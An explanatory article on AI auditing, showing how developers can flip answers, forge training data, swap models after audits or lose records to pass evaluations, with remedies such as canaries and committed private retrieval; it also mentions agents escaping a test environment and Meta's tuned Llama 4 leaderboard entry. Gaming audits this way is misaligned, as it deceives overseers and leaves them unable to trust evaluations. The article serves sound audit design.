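# Auditing AI systems when developers can retrain models to pass the audit

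## What does an AI audit test, and what can the developer change first?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, usually to find out whether it meets criteria set in advance. The criteria may come from a law, a contract or the company's own claims about its product. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, compare AI audits with those in the American car industry, which check both compliance with safety rules and the fuel economy that manufacturers advertise. AI audits are more complicated because the developer, the organisation that trains a model, usually also serves it to users from its own computers, and it can alter the model before, during and after the audit.

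Meta's response to scam advertisements in Japan shows the difficulty in a simple form. In 2024 a flood of these advertisements on Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram, had upset Japanese regulators, and the company feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Jeff Horwitz described its response in a December 2025 Reuters article, which was based on internal Meta documents and is reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's staff had realised that regulators searched the Ad Library, the company's public database of advertisements, as a "simple test" of how well it handled scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. They aimed to make such content "not findable" for "regulators,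 investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing. Japan did not impose the rule, and Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States and Europe. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would have cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

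Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that there was nothing misleading about this, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Meta did delete them, but the regulators were judging the whole platform by their search results, and Meta had removed scam ads more thoroughly from those results than from the rest of the platform. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, interpret the case as an audit failure because a company that can see the auditor's questions can fix the answers to those questions and leave the rest of the system unchanged. They write that Meta monitored the regulators' own searches, but Reuters reported only that Meta copied popular searches by Japanese users and believed regulators were seeing the same results. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission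 said that its investigation had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements" on Facebook and Instagram, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026).

### The parts of an AI product

Meta had to delete advertisements one by one, but an AI developer can use faster methods, which change different parts of the product.

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a job application, into an output, such as a reply or a score. The developer doesn't write the model's behaviour rule by rule, but runs a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. The weights and the code that runs them determine what the model does, so a product with new weights contains a different model, even if its name stays the same.

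Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It changes the model's weights, and a developer can use it to make the model refuse certain requests, adopt a certain tone or do better on a certain kind of task. A system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of the user's message, such as an instruction to give no medical advice. It steers the reply because the model processes it together with the message. An output filter is a separate program that checks the reply before the user sees it and blocks or replaces it if it breaks a rule. A developer can change the prompt or the filter without retraining the model, so the weights stay the same.

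If an auditor asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the refusal may come from fine-tuning, the system prompt or a filter, or the model may lack the knowledge. These cases can look the same to the auditor, but only a model that lacks the knowledge would still be unable to answer if someone removed the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the possible kinds of access, a version of the model with minimal safeguards, so that refusals do not distort a test of ability. It also lists the version that users get, the system prompts, and the routing rules by which some products pass a request to one of several models.

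### What auditors look for, and what they get to see

A fairness audit tests whether a system treats groups of people differently. For example, according to Cen and Alur, New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools requires employers to have such a tool checked for disparate impact before first use and every year after that, and to publish a summary. One common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable outcome. If a tool recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the gap is 10 percentage points, and the auditor compares it with the tolerance that applies.

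A capability audit tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network without human help. A provenance audit examines what data a developer trained a model on, or what earlier model the developer built it from. For example, a novelist might want to know whether a developer trained a chatbot on her books. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists techniques for answering such questions, including membership inference, which looks for signs that a particular record was in the training data.

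A good result in one kind of audit is weak evidence of how a system would do in the others. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out that the same training data can produce either a discriminatory hiring model or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it, so an auditor who knows everything about the data still has to test the finished model.

How thoroughly an auditor can test an AI system depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, but can't see the weights or code. An auditor with access to the weights can inspect the calculations between input and output, and one who holds a copy of the model can also run it independently of the developer. Intermediate levels of access may include the system prompt, the stored logs or the numerical score behind a yes-or-no answer. Cen and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing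 a car, and full access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. They think black-box access is often more than enough, because it shows how the finished product behaves, requires less technical skill and protects the developer's trade secrets. They would consider capping the number of queries, since an outsider with enough of them could in theory reconstruct the model.

That case for black-box access assumes that the developer reports the model's answers honestly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what happens when the developer doesn't. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, models that sort inputs into two classes, and simulated a developer who sometimes reported a model's real answer and sometimes its answer to a similar input that it classified the other way. Then they trained a detector to distinguish the real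 answers from the substitutes. With only the query and the yes-or-no answer, the detector did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the numerical score behind each answer raised the detector's average performance by 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The model's last internal layer added another 0.06 and the first layer 0.05.

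When the team measured a fairness gap with no cheating by the developer, it found nearly the reverse. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own model was reasonably large, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor therefore mostly needs more queries if it trusts the developer, and more access to the model if it doesn't. These classifiers took only five numbers as input, and the figures will not carry over to a large chatbot. A developer could also try to fake the internal layers, though Goyal and colleagues consider that harder than flipping an answer.

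Outsiders often get much less access than either side of this debate has in mind. After autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

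### Four ways an audit can mislead

The developer may give the auditor different answers from those it gives users. To do so it has to recognise the auditor, which is seldom hard. Godinot and colleagues note that regulatory audits are typically declared in advance or easy to detect. Auditors and users may also see different things without anyone deciding to return false answers, for instance when a company serves researchers through a separate interface with other settings and leaves it out of date. Godinot and colleagues cite studies in which the data that platforms shared with researchers contained errors or did not reflect what users experienced.

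A second possibility is that the developer trains the model for the test. The auditor then examines the same model that everyone else uses, but the good results hold only for inputs close to the test questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a developer who knows the audit questions constructs training data around them and then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by a series of simple questions, entirely by the rules. The tree answers every audit question correctly and returns zero for any input that is not close to one of them. In a milder variant, the developer forges no data but trains many models and submits the one that looks best. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), even an auditor who repeats the training with the same code and data would not notice this, because the manipulation lies in the choice of model;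 detecting it would take a search plan registered beforehand, together with an audit of code and data. Training for the test also happens without any such scheme, when training data collected from the web includes audit questions, or when a team keeps adjusting a model until a well-known score improves.

The third way is to replace the model after the test. An ordinary product update does this, so it need not involve bad intent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". The model can even change during a study. In 2020, Facebook altered an algorithm without notice while researchers were studying its effect on political polarisation. Brundage and colleagues also credit government testers in Britain and the United States with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Testing ought to work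 this way, but it means that the released model differs from the one in which the testers found the problems. A developer acting in bad faith could submit a cautious model for the audit, then go back to a more profitable one. Outsiders may be unable to tell these two kinds of update apart unless something such as secure hardware ties the service to the audited weights.

Finally, the developer may discard the records that would show what the model used to do. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in March, its developer retrains it in April, and a complaint arrives in June. An investigator needs a snapshot of the March model, which is a complete copy with everything needed to run it again, and preferably an output log, which records what users asked and what the model answered. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a similar case, in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer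 clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document store or an update to the underlying model. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs may be unable to reproduce the behaviour if the developer has silently updated the model since. Some of the evidence, including the internal calculations and the full text the assistant was given when it answered, disappears within moments because systems rarely save it.

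Old records can also drop out of view without anyone destroying them. Meta changed its Ad Library to show only active ads by default, so default searches no longer returned fraudulent ads it had already blocked. Developers also have ordinary reasons to delete records, such as storage costs and user privacy. Whether a deletion breaks the law depends in part on whether the company could already expect a lawsuit or an investigation.

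Only two of the practices described here, giving the auditor false answers and forging training data around a known test, require an intent to deceive. Replaced models and missing records result from normal work at a company that updates its product often. A rule that punished only bad faith would therefore not address the most common causes of a misleading audit. It would also be hard to enforce against deliberate deception, because the developer holds the evidence of intent.

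### Terms from cryptography and law

Some remedies come from cryptography. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. An auditor who records the hash of the model's weights on the day of the test can later check whether a file the developer provides is identical to the original.

A commitment is a published value that binds a developer to one model without revealing it. In a dispute, the developer can disclose that model but cannot substitute a different one.

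A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A developer could use one to show, without revealing the weights, that the model it had committed to reached a certain accuracy on the audit questions.

None of these would expose the decision tree in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, because it gives the correct answers to the audit questions.

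Other remedies come from the law of evidence and commercial practice. Spoliation is the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. When evidence is missing, a court may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the evidence would have hurt the party that lost or destroyed it. Escrow is the deposit of something, such as a snapshot, with an independent holder who releases it only on agreed conditions. The chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it.

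## How many answers must change to pass a black-box audit?

A developer that recognises an audit can pass it without making its model any fairer. It runs the model on the auditor's questions, changes a few of the answers before sending them, and serves everyone else as before.

Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women. The tool recommends 60 of the men (30%) and 40 of the women (20%), so its demographic parity gap is 0.10. The auditor passes the tool if the size of the gap is at most the tolerance, usually written ε.

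If the developer now changes one woman's rejection to a recommendation, the women's rate rises by 1/200 and the gap shrinks by 0.005. Rejecting one of the recommended men would have the same effect. When the groups differ in size, a change in the smaller group matters more, because each person makes up a larger share of it. From this Godinot and colleagues derive the smallest number of answers, m, that the developer has to flip:

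m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up to a whole number

Here d is the model's true gap on the audit questions, and n_min is the number of questions about the smaller group. If the tolerance is 0.09, the hiring tool's gap exceeds it by 0.01, and the developer needs 0.01 × 200 = 2 flips, or two false answers out of 400, to pass the audit.

Unbalanced samples make cheating easier still. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, one flip would move their rate by 0.025, more than enough to hide the same excess. The bound also extends to other fairness measures. For example, equal opportunity compares how often the model gives a favourable answer to people in each group who merit one. Only these people count towards n_min, so the developer may need even fewer flips.

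### Canary queries

An auditor can try to catch false answers by planting canary queries, questions whose true answers it already knows. Godinot and colleagues give the probability that at least one canary exposes the developer:

P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

The audit contains n questions, k of which are canaries, and the developer flips m of the answers. With probability q, a canary looks to the developer like any other question, and its answer is then flipped with probability m/n. If the developer recognises the canary, it answers honestly. The chance that one canary's answer is unaltered is therefore 1 − qm/n, and the chance that all k are unaltered is (1 − qm/n)^k.

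With two flips in 400 questions and 20 canaries that the developer can't recognise (q = 1), the auditor's chance of catching the developer, P, is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. By the same formula, the auditor would need 139 canaries, over a third of the audit, for an even chance.

The auditor also needs a source of true answers. Godinot and colleagues suggest paying people to label the questions or asking the developer's public service the same questions. Human labels record the correct answers, which an honest model will sometimes get wrong, so a mismatch may only be an error. The public service shows what the model tells ordinary users. If the model then gives the auditor a different answer, falsification is a much more likely explanation, though the developer could also have updated the model between the two queries.

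### Why one source of answers is not enough

Without outside knowledge of this kind, the auditor can't detect cheating by a careful developer. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues give a short proof in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. They assume that the developer answers auditors through a dedicated interface and knows the questions and the fairness measure. The developer sends its real answers if they pass, and otherwise looks for a set of answers that would. Such a set must exist, or every developer would fail on those questions and the audit would be pointless. The developer can also keep the false answers consistent with one another, so that they match the answers a fair model would have given. Extra questions don't help, because the developer can falsify those answers as well.

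This is also why the detector Goyal and colleagues trained did no better than guessing when it saw only yes-or-no answers. A "yes" doesn't show which input produced it, so the detector would have had to learn the audited model itself.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the audit interface with a source that the developer has not doctored for the auditor, such as the public website. If both accept the same inputs and should return the same data, a single mismatch is enough reason to suspect manipulation. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found such discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public interface.

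Often the two sources can't be compared this directly. A hiring tool's audit interface might have a field for gender, while the public portal accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess the applicant's gender from the first name. A simple rule based on the last letter is right for 94.2% of a set of French names. With that rule, even an honest developer would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor therefore sets a threshold that an honest developer would exceed only 5% of the time, and treats anything above it as a sign of manipulation.

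The team tested this on a simulated developer whose model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model gave women the favourable prediction at 24% of the men's rate, far below the 80% that a US guideline on hiring treats as acceptable. The developer changed some of the women's unfavourable answers to favourable ones on the audit interface. Changing about 32% of them was enough to pass an audit that used one source. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons caught the developer 70% of the time. Using about 340 raised this to 100% but made the estimate of fairness less precise. These figures are rough, because the paper's formula gives close to 100% with 127 comparisons.

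The method fails if the developer can also recognise the auditor on the public website. Auditors can make this harder by changing their internet addresses and imitating ordinary users. They also need an independent estimate of how often the name rule is wrong, for example from census data. If the developer supplied that estimate, it could exaggerate the error rate enough to explain all the mismatches.

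### Private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor with no second source may still know what good answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an auditor who has a labelled dataset and becomes suspicious if the developer's answers disagree with too many of the labels.

A public dataset gives no protection against manipulation, because a developer that knows the labels and the threshold can choose answers that are fair and accurate enough to look honest. The proof assumes that such answers exist, but if they didn't, the auditor could conclude that the developer was unfair without asking it anything.

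If the dataset is private, the developer has to guess, and its best strategy is to close the fairness gap with as few changes as possible and hope that the result still looks plausible. The chance of catching it depends on the distance between the auditor's labels and the nearest set of answers that would count as fair, and on how much error the auditor tolerates. If this distance equals the tolerated error, detection is certain. If the labels are already perfectly fair, the distance is zero and the auditor never catches the developer, because moving the answers towards fairness keeps them within the range the auditor accepts.

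The team tested this on photographs of celebrities and census records on employment in Minnesota. The simulated developers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points using published methods for making models fairer. These methods work for deception because repairing a model and deceiving an auditor both require finding the smallest change that closes the gap, except that the cheating developer changes only the answers to the auditor's questions.

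The researchers then raised the number of audit questions from 100 to 5,000. The gap that a developer could hide fell towards zero when the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, but not in the other three cases. Smiling is easy to recognise, so honest models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict threshold. On harder tasks honest models make more mistakes, and a developer can pass off false answers as ordinary mistakes. Private labels are therefore least useful for decisions on which good models often disagree, which include many decisions about people.

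### Hiding the questions

Meta could clean up its search results because it could predict the searches, and the cheating developers above could flip the right answers because they knew which ones the auditor would use. Godinot and colleagues' protocol, R²esPIR, takes this knowledge away. It relies on private information retrieval, a technique for reading one record in a database without revealing to the database's owner which record it was. The protocol runs as follows:

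1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large candidate set of questions. Either can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The developer runs its model on the whole candidate set and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a value that commits it to this table.
3. The auditor picks its real audit questions at random from the candidate set. For each one it sends an encrypted list, with a 1 for the column of the table that holds the answer and a 0 for every other column.
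4. The developer multiplies the table by the encrypted list and returns the result. The encryption allows this multiplication without decrypting the list, so the developer never learns where the 1 was.
5. The auditor decrypts the result and reads off the answer. It checks the replies against the digest, then calculates the fairness gap and looks for altered canaries.

The commitment comes from *VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024), which showed that making the digest ties even a dishonest server to one fixed table before the first request. The developer therefore can't change its answers partway through the audit.

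Having the developer commit to all its answers before the auditor picks questions at random would also stop it from tailoring those answers to the audit. Private retrieval also keeps the developer from learning the questions afterwards, so the auditor can reuse them. Godinot and colleagues add that the auditor learns only the answers it asked for. The design may not ensure this, because each reply contains a whole column of the table, and private retrieval is meant to protect the person asking rather than the owner of the data.

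#### What the theorem shows

The developer now has to prepare for a random sample that it can't see. Godinot and colleagues' main theorem gives a number of flips that is enough to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min, rounded up

In this formula, d is the true gap on the candidate set, N_min is the number of candidate questions about the smaller group, n_min is still the number of questions about the smaller group in the audit, and δ is the risk of failing that the developer accepts. The square root is a safety margin, needed because a random sample can look less fair than the set it came from. A cautious developer therefore has to shrink the gap to well below the tolerance. The theorem doesn't rule out passing with fewer flips.

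In the hiring example, there are 2,000 candidate applications, half of them from women, and the audit uses 400. For a 95% chance of passing, the margin is √(2 ln 80 / 200), or about 0.21. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.09, so even a gap of zero would not satisfy the theorem's condition. The developer can at most remove the gap completely, which takes 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 flips. That would falsify 5% of the answers instead of 0.5%, and the chance of detection with 20 unrecognisable canaries would rise from 9.5% to 64%.

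The protocol deters a developer only to the extent that the developer wants to be sure of passing, so the size of the candidate set does not produce this gain by itself. Detection by canaries depends on the share of answers that are false, and a developer willing to bring the gap just down to the tolerance would flip 10 answers in 2,000, the same 0.5% as before. That developer would fail about half the time, because a random sample is roughly as likely to land above the tolerance as below it.

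#### Numbers, costs and assumptions

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets and calculated what a developer would need to do to hide half of each model's gap. They assumed the developer wanted an 80% chance of passing an audit that used half of the candidate questions. The table shows four of their seven cases, with the probability of detection by 50 canaries.

| Prediction task and groups compared | Flips, ordinary audit | Flips, R²esPIR | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, R²esPIR |
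|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 2% | 3% |

The chance of detection roughly doubles in most cases when there are few canaries, and rises somewhat less when there are many. The hate speech audit stays weak because the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the questions and the initial gap is tiny.

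These percentages come from the formulas, not from staged attempts to cheat, and the doubling depends heavily on the set-up. In all seven cases the safety margin is larger than the tolerance, so the calculation assumes that the developer hides the entire gap under R²esPIR. In the ordinary audit it hides half the gap, so switching to R²esPIR doubles its share of false answers. If the tolerance were a tenth of the true gap, the developer would have to hide nine-tenths of the gap in an ordinary audit, and the share would rise by only about 11%.

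The cryptography takes little time and bandwidth for audits of this size. A table of 128 KiB can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and one retrieval from it took about a millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. With a table of 8 GiB, a retrieval took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB of traffic. These figures exclude storage and the preparation, which the two sides have to repeat if a reply ever fails the check against the digest. *Verifiable PIR with Small Client Storage* (Rathee, Lee and Popa, 2025) reports that VeriSimplePIR requires the person asking to keep over 1 GiB of data for an 8 GiB table, and offers a version that needs 512 KiB. For a large model, most of the computation would probably go into running it on thousands of questions that the auditor never looks at.

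R²esPIR works only if the candidate set resembles the cases the model handles in real use, since a developer can behave well on the candidate questions and badly elsewhere. It still depends on canaries, because hiding the questions makes lying take more work but doesn't reveal a lie. It also assumes an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) is one of the few works to drop that assumption, and deals with a developer that has an accomplice among several auditors.

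Most importantly, R²esPIR addresses altered answers but does not stop a developer from retraining the model. The digest commits the developer to a table of answers, but it doesn't show which model produced them or which model users will get next week. The developer also knows every candidate question, so it could train a model to do well on them and then report that model's real answers.

### When the model changes after the audit

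Yan and Zhang addressed retraining in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) with a standard called manipulation-proofness. They assume that the developer answers honestly during the audit and may replace the model afterwards, but only with one that gives the same answers to the audit questions, because the auditor could ask them again. Many models may meet this condition. An audit is manipulation-proof if their fairness gaps all lie within a narrow range, so that the developer can't gain much by switching between them.

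Two years later, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this standard is out of reach for very flexible models. If a model can fit any pattern of answers, the auditor can't use its answer to one question to infer its answers to the rest. A gap can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, so an auditor who has tested no one faces a range of 2. Testing narrows that range only by the share of men tested plus the share of women tested, so testing 10% of each leaves a range of 1.8. Which people the auditor picks makes no difference, so no way of choosing questions beats a random sample.

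Real models are less flexible than this, so the team measured how much freedom a developer would have with 500 configurations of four common model types, from linear models to large collections of decision trees. In most cases, choosing the configuration that was hardest to audit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. They concluded that a developer using high-capacity models can always game such an audit with little loss of accuracy. On the two larger datasets, however, the configurations that predicted best left the developer almost no freedom, so a developer that simply picks the most accurate model would be easy to audit. The experiments didn't include language models, which have far greater capacity than any of the models tested.

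Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, have since worked out how much unfairness a developer can add after an audit of a given size. They count the people whose outcomes it could change to widen the gap, N, and subtract the number of people the auditor has tested, B. The gap can then grow by at least

(N − B) / s_max

where s_max is the size of the larger group. Suppose the hiring tool will judge 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and recommends 30% and 20% of them as before. The developer could widen the gap by recommending the 700 rejected men or rejecting the 200 recommended women, so N is 900. Even if the auditor tested 400 people and chose them perfectly, 500 would remain, and the gap could grow by 0.5, from 0.10 to 0.60.

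An auditor who chose people this way would also get a distorted picture of the original model, because the sample would contain only rejected men and recommended women. Verma and colleagues show that requiring the sample to reflect the model's true gap between men and women gives the developer more room to manipulate the audit, since the auditor must use some of its questions on people whose outcomes the developer has no reason to change.

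These bounds assume the developer can build any model. The researchers found much smaller changes with ordinary models. For a simple linear model that predicted reoffending, an audit of more than about 50 people left the developer very little freedom to make the model less fair while keeping every audited answer the same. Larger audits also reduced this freedom for a small neural network, but did not eliminate it.

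## Can a model be trained to pass an honestly run test?

A developer that trains its model for the test can pass an audit without altering any answers or replacing the model afterwards, so canary queries find nothing wrong.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues study this problem in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, the source of the decision tree that answers every audit question correctly and returns zero almost everywhere else. In their main example, an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims. The insurer saves money with every denial and doesn't want to show anyone the model, while an auditor wants evidence that the model's decisions are accurate.

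### What the certificate proves

Cryptographers have designed certification schemes for this situation. A typical one works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses the test cases, or takes a public set, and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer commits to its model and, in some schemes, to its training data.
3. The developer gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets the required standard on the test cases, and the auditor certifies the model.
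4. Each answer that a customer later receives comes with a proof that the certified model produced it.

The last step prevents the insurer from certifying a careful model and then serving a harsher one. But an insurer that has seen the test cases in step 1 can choose a model to suit them in step 2. A flexible model can store the right answers to a thousand known cases and follow a different rule for all others. The insurer can commit to this model, prove that it is accurate on the test cases, and serve it to every customer. All the proofs are valid, but they cover only the test cases, and the auditor wanted to know how the model would treat future claims.

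Some schemes also require proof that the developer followed a standard training procedure. This doesn't help, because the developer does follow the procedure, but on training data it made up. Luck and colleagues call this data forging. It differs from data poisoning, in which an outsider slips bad examples into the data of a developer who wants a good model. In data forging, the developer controls all the data and tries to deceive the auditor, who sees neither the data nor the model.

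### How large the gap can be

The team tested data forging on six public datasets. Two cover credit, and the others cover employment, income, reoffending and crime rates. They set aside 30% of each dataset to represent future cases and gave the simulated developer an audit set of 1,000 cases, or 500 for one small dataset. With decision trees, they could produce a model that was over 99% accurate on the audit set and less than 30% accurate on fresh cases. That is worse than random guessing on these yes-or-no questions because the developer deliberately taught the model wrong answers.

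In a more realistic variant, the developer tried to deny as many people as possible, since an insurer would have little use for a model that is simply wrong. The employment data stood in for insurance claims. At full strength, the model denied almost everyone in the fresh data, while its denial rate on the audit set stayed close to an honest model's. Its accuracy on the fresh data fell only to about 60%, because denial was the right answer in about 60% of those cases.

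Fairness audits were just as easy to pass. On three datasets, the gap between men and women was close to 0 on the audit set and close to the maximum of 1 on fresh cases. The team reports that the attacks also work when the developer knows only a small fraction of the audit set, though the difference between audit and fresh results must then be smaller, because the audit cases the developer doesn't know are effectively fresh cases.

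The evidence is weaker for neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots. Luck and colleagues prove that the attack works on decision trees that keep splitting until they fit every training example, but they have no such proof for neural networks. On the employment data, their networks averaged 88.82% accuracy on the audit set and 69.83% on fresh cases. An adapted attack also worked on XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. None of the experiments used a language model.

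To look for forged data, an auditor can check whether the data could come from the same population as the test cases, and cryptographic proofs allow this without revealing the data. The team tried two standard statistical tests on one feature at a time: Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares how widely the values are spread. The tests detected none of the forged datasets at a setting that should raise a false alarm for about 5% of honest ones.

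The forged data matched the audit set more closely than honest data did, because the developer had built it largely from the audit cases. Welch's statistic for age, which is zero when the two averages are identical, was about 0.7 for honest data and about 0.01 or less for forged data. An auditor might find the close match suspicious, but the developer could loosen it by accepting a higher risk of failing the audit. Luck and colleagues also prove that a developer can make forged data resemble the audit set on many other summary statistics. If the scheme allowed the auditor to search the training data directly for the audit cases, that might still expose the forgery.

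### Nine published schemes

The team then reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable if the auditor uses public test data, which their designers suggest as an option.

The other three are vulnerable as they stand. In one, the developer supplies the data for its own fairness test. Another relies on the developer to commit to its real training data. The last certifies differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the model. The developer can defeat it without seeing any test data, because the guarantee depends on each person appearing only once in the training data.

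One of the three resistant schemes already requires the developer to commit to its model before the customer reveals the test set. Both sides also put down a deposit, and the developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised. The other two schemes check the answers that customers receive while the model is in use. Luck and colleagues stress that they have not broken the cryptography in any of the nine schemes. The vulnerable ones prove what they were designed to prove, but that isn't enough for an audit.

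### Fix the model, then draw the test

The proposed remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor draws test cases at random from the population the model will serve. The developer then proves its result on these cases as before. It can still train the model however it likes, but since it doesn't know which cases will be drawn, it can do well on them only by doing well in general.

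Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the number of cases the auditor needs. Let r be the model's true error rate and r̂ its error rate on n independent test cases. The probability that the two differ by δ or more is limited by

P(|r̂ − r| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so

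n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005, or about 738.

The inequality is cautious, and the approximation that pollsters normally use gives about 385 for the same margin.

The number of cases needed doesn't depend on how many people the model will judge or how complicated the model is. But the developer must fix the model before the cases are drawn. Errors then turn up in the sample about as often as they do in the population, and a model that is right 30% of the time has less than a 1 in 10^300 chance of scoring 99% on 738 fresh cases. If the developer sees the cases first, the inequality no longer applies, because the developer can search all possible models for one that looks good on that sample.

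The auditor has to allow for the margin when setting the pass mark. Suppose a regulator tolerates an error rate of up to 10%, and the auditor passes any model that gets no more than 15% of 738 cases wrong. A model with a true error rate of 10% or less will pass at least 95% of the time, and one with a true rate above 20% will fail at least 95% of the time. A model with a true rate between those two could pass or fail.

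Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. In examples from Luck and colleagues, a margin of 2 points requires 10,000 cases and a margin of 1 point requires 40,000, with less than a 0.1% chance of a wrong result in either direction. The zero-knowledge proof also requires more computation for larger samples.

Measuring a fairness gap takes even more data, because the auditor has to estimate two rates and the errors can add up. In the hiring example, a sample of 200 men and 200 women left a margin of error of 21 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 3,500 people from each group.

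### Why a test wears out

The developer usually sees the test cases during the audit, so it can train its next model on them. If the auditor reuses them, the audit returns to the insecure order, in which the developer knows the test before it commits to a model. Each retrained model therefore needs a new sample, with new correct answers if the audit measures accuracy. Luck and colleagues mention that the auditor could instead hide the cases from the developer cryptographically, even during the audit, or keep auditing the model on real users' data.

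Secret test cases are also less useful if the developer can make many attempts. If the developer enters 27 models, all fixed in advance, and the auditor tests them on the same cases, the chance that at least one result is badly off can be up to 27 times as high as for a single model. By the same inequality, the auditor would need about 1,400 cases instead of 738 to be 95% confident in all 27 results. That is feasible, but the auditor has to know how many models the developer tried. Even if the auditor draws new cases for each attempt, a bad model with a 5% chance of passing each time is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts.

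The guarantee covers only the population from which the auditor drew the cases. If the insurer starts selling policies in a region with different risks, or a chatbot's users start asking about other subjects, the result may no longer hold. The sample can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one case out of 1,000, 738 test cases have a 48% chance of including no example of it. The guarantee ends when the developer replaces the model.

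### Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. Because visitors keep asking new questions, a developer can't simply have a model memorise the test.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone could download. Its announcement, which the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, advertised an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", but the downloadable version was a different one. Willison also quoted a statement from LMArena that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons,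 according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The standard version later ranked 32nd, although the differences in score between models were often small.

The high score was probably accurate for the experimental version, because voters preferred its answers. New questions prevent memorisation, but they don't stop a developer from training a model to give the kind of answer that wins votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that tuning a version of Maverick that could be near the top had been "relatively easy", and that the released model had no such tuning.

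In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. Meta also denied training on benchmark questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

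#### Publishing only the best score

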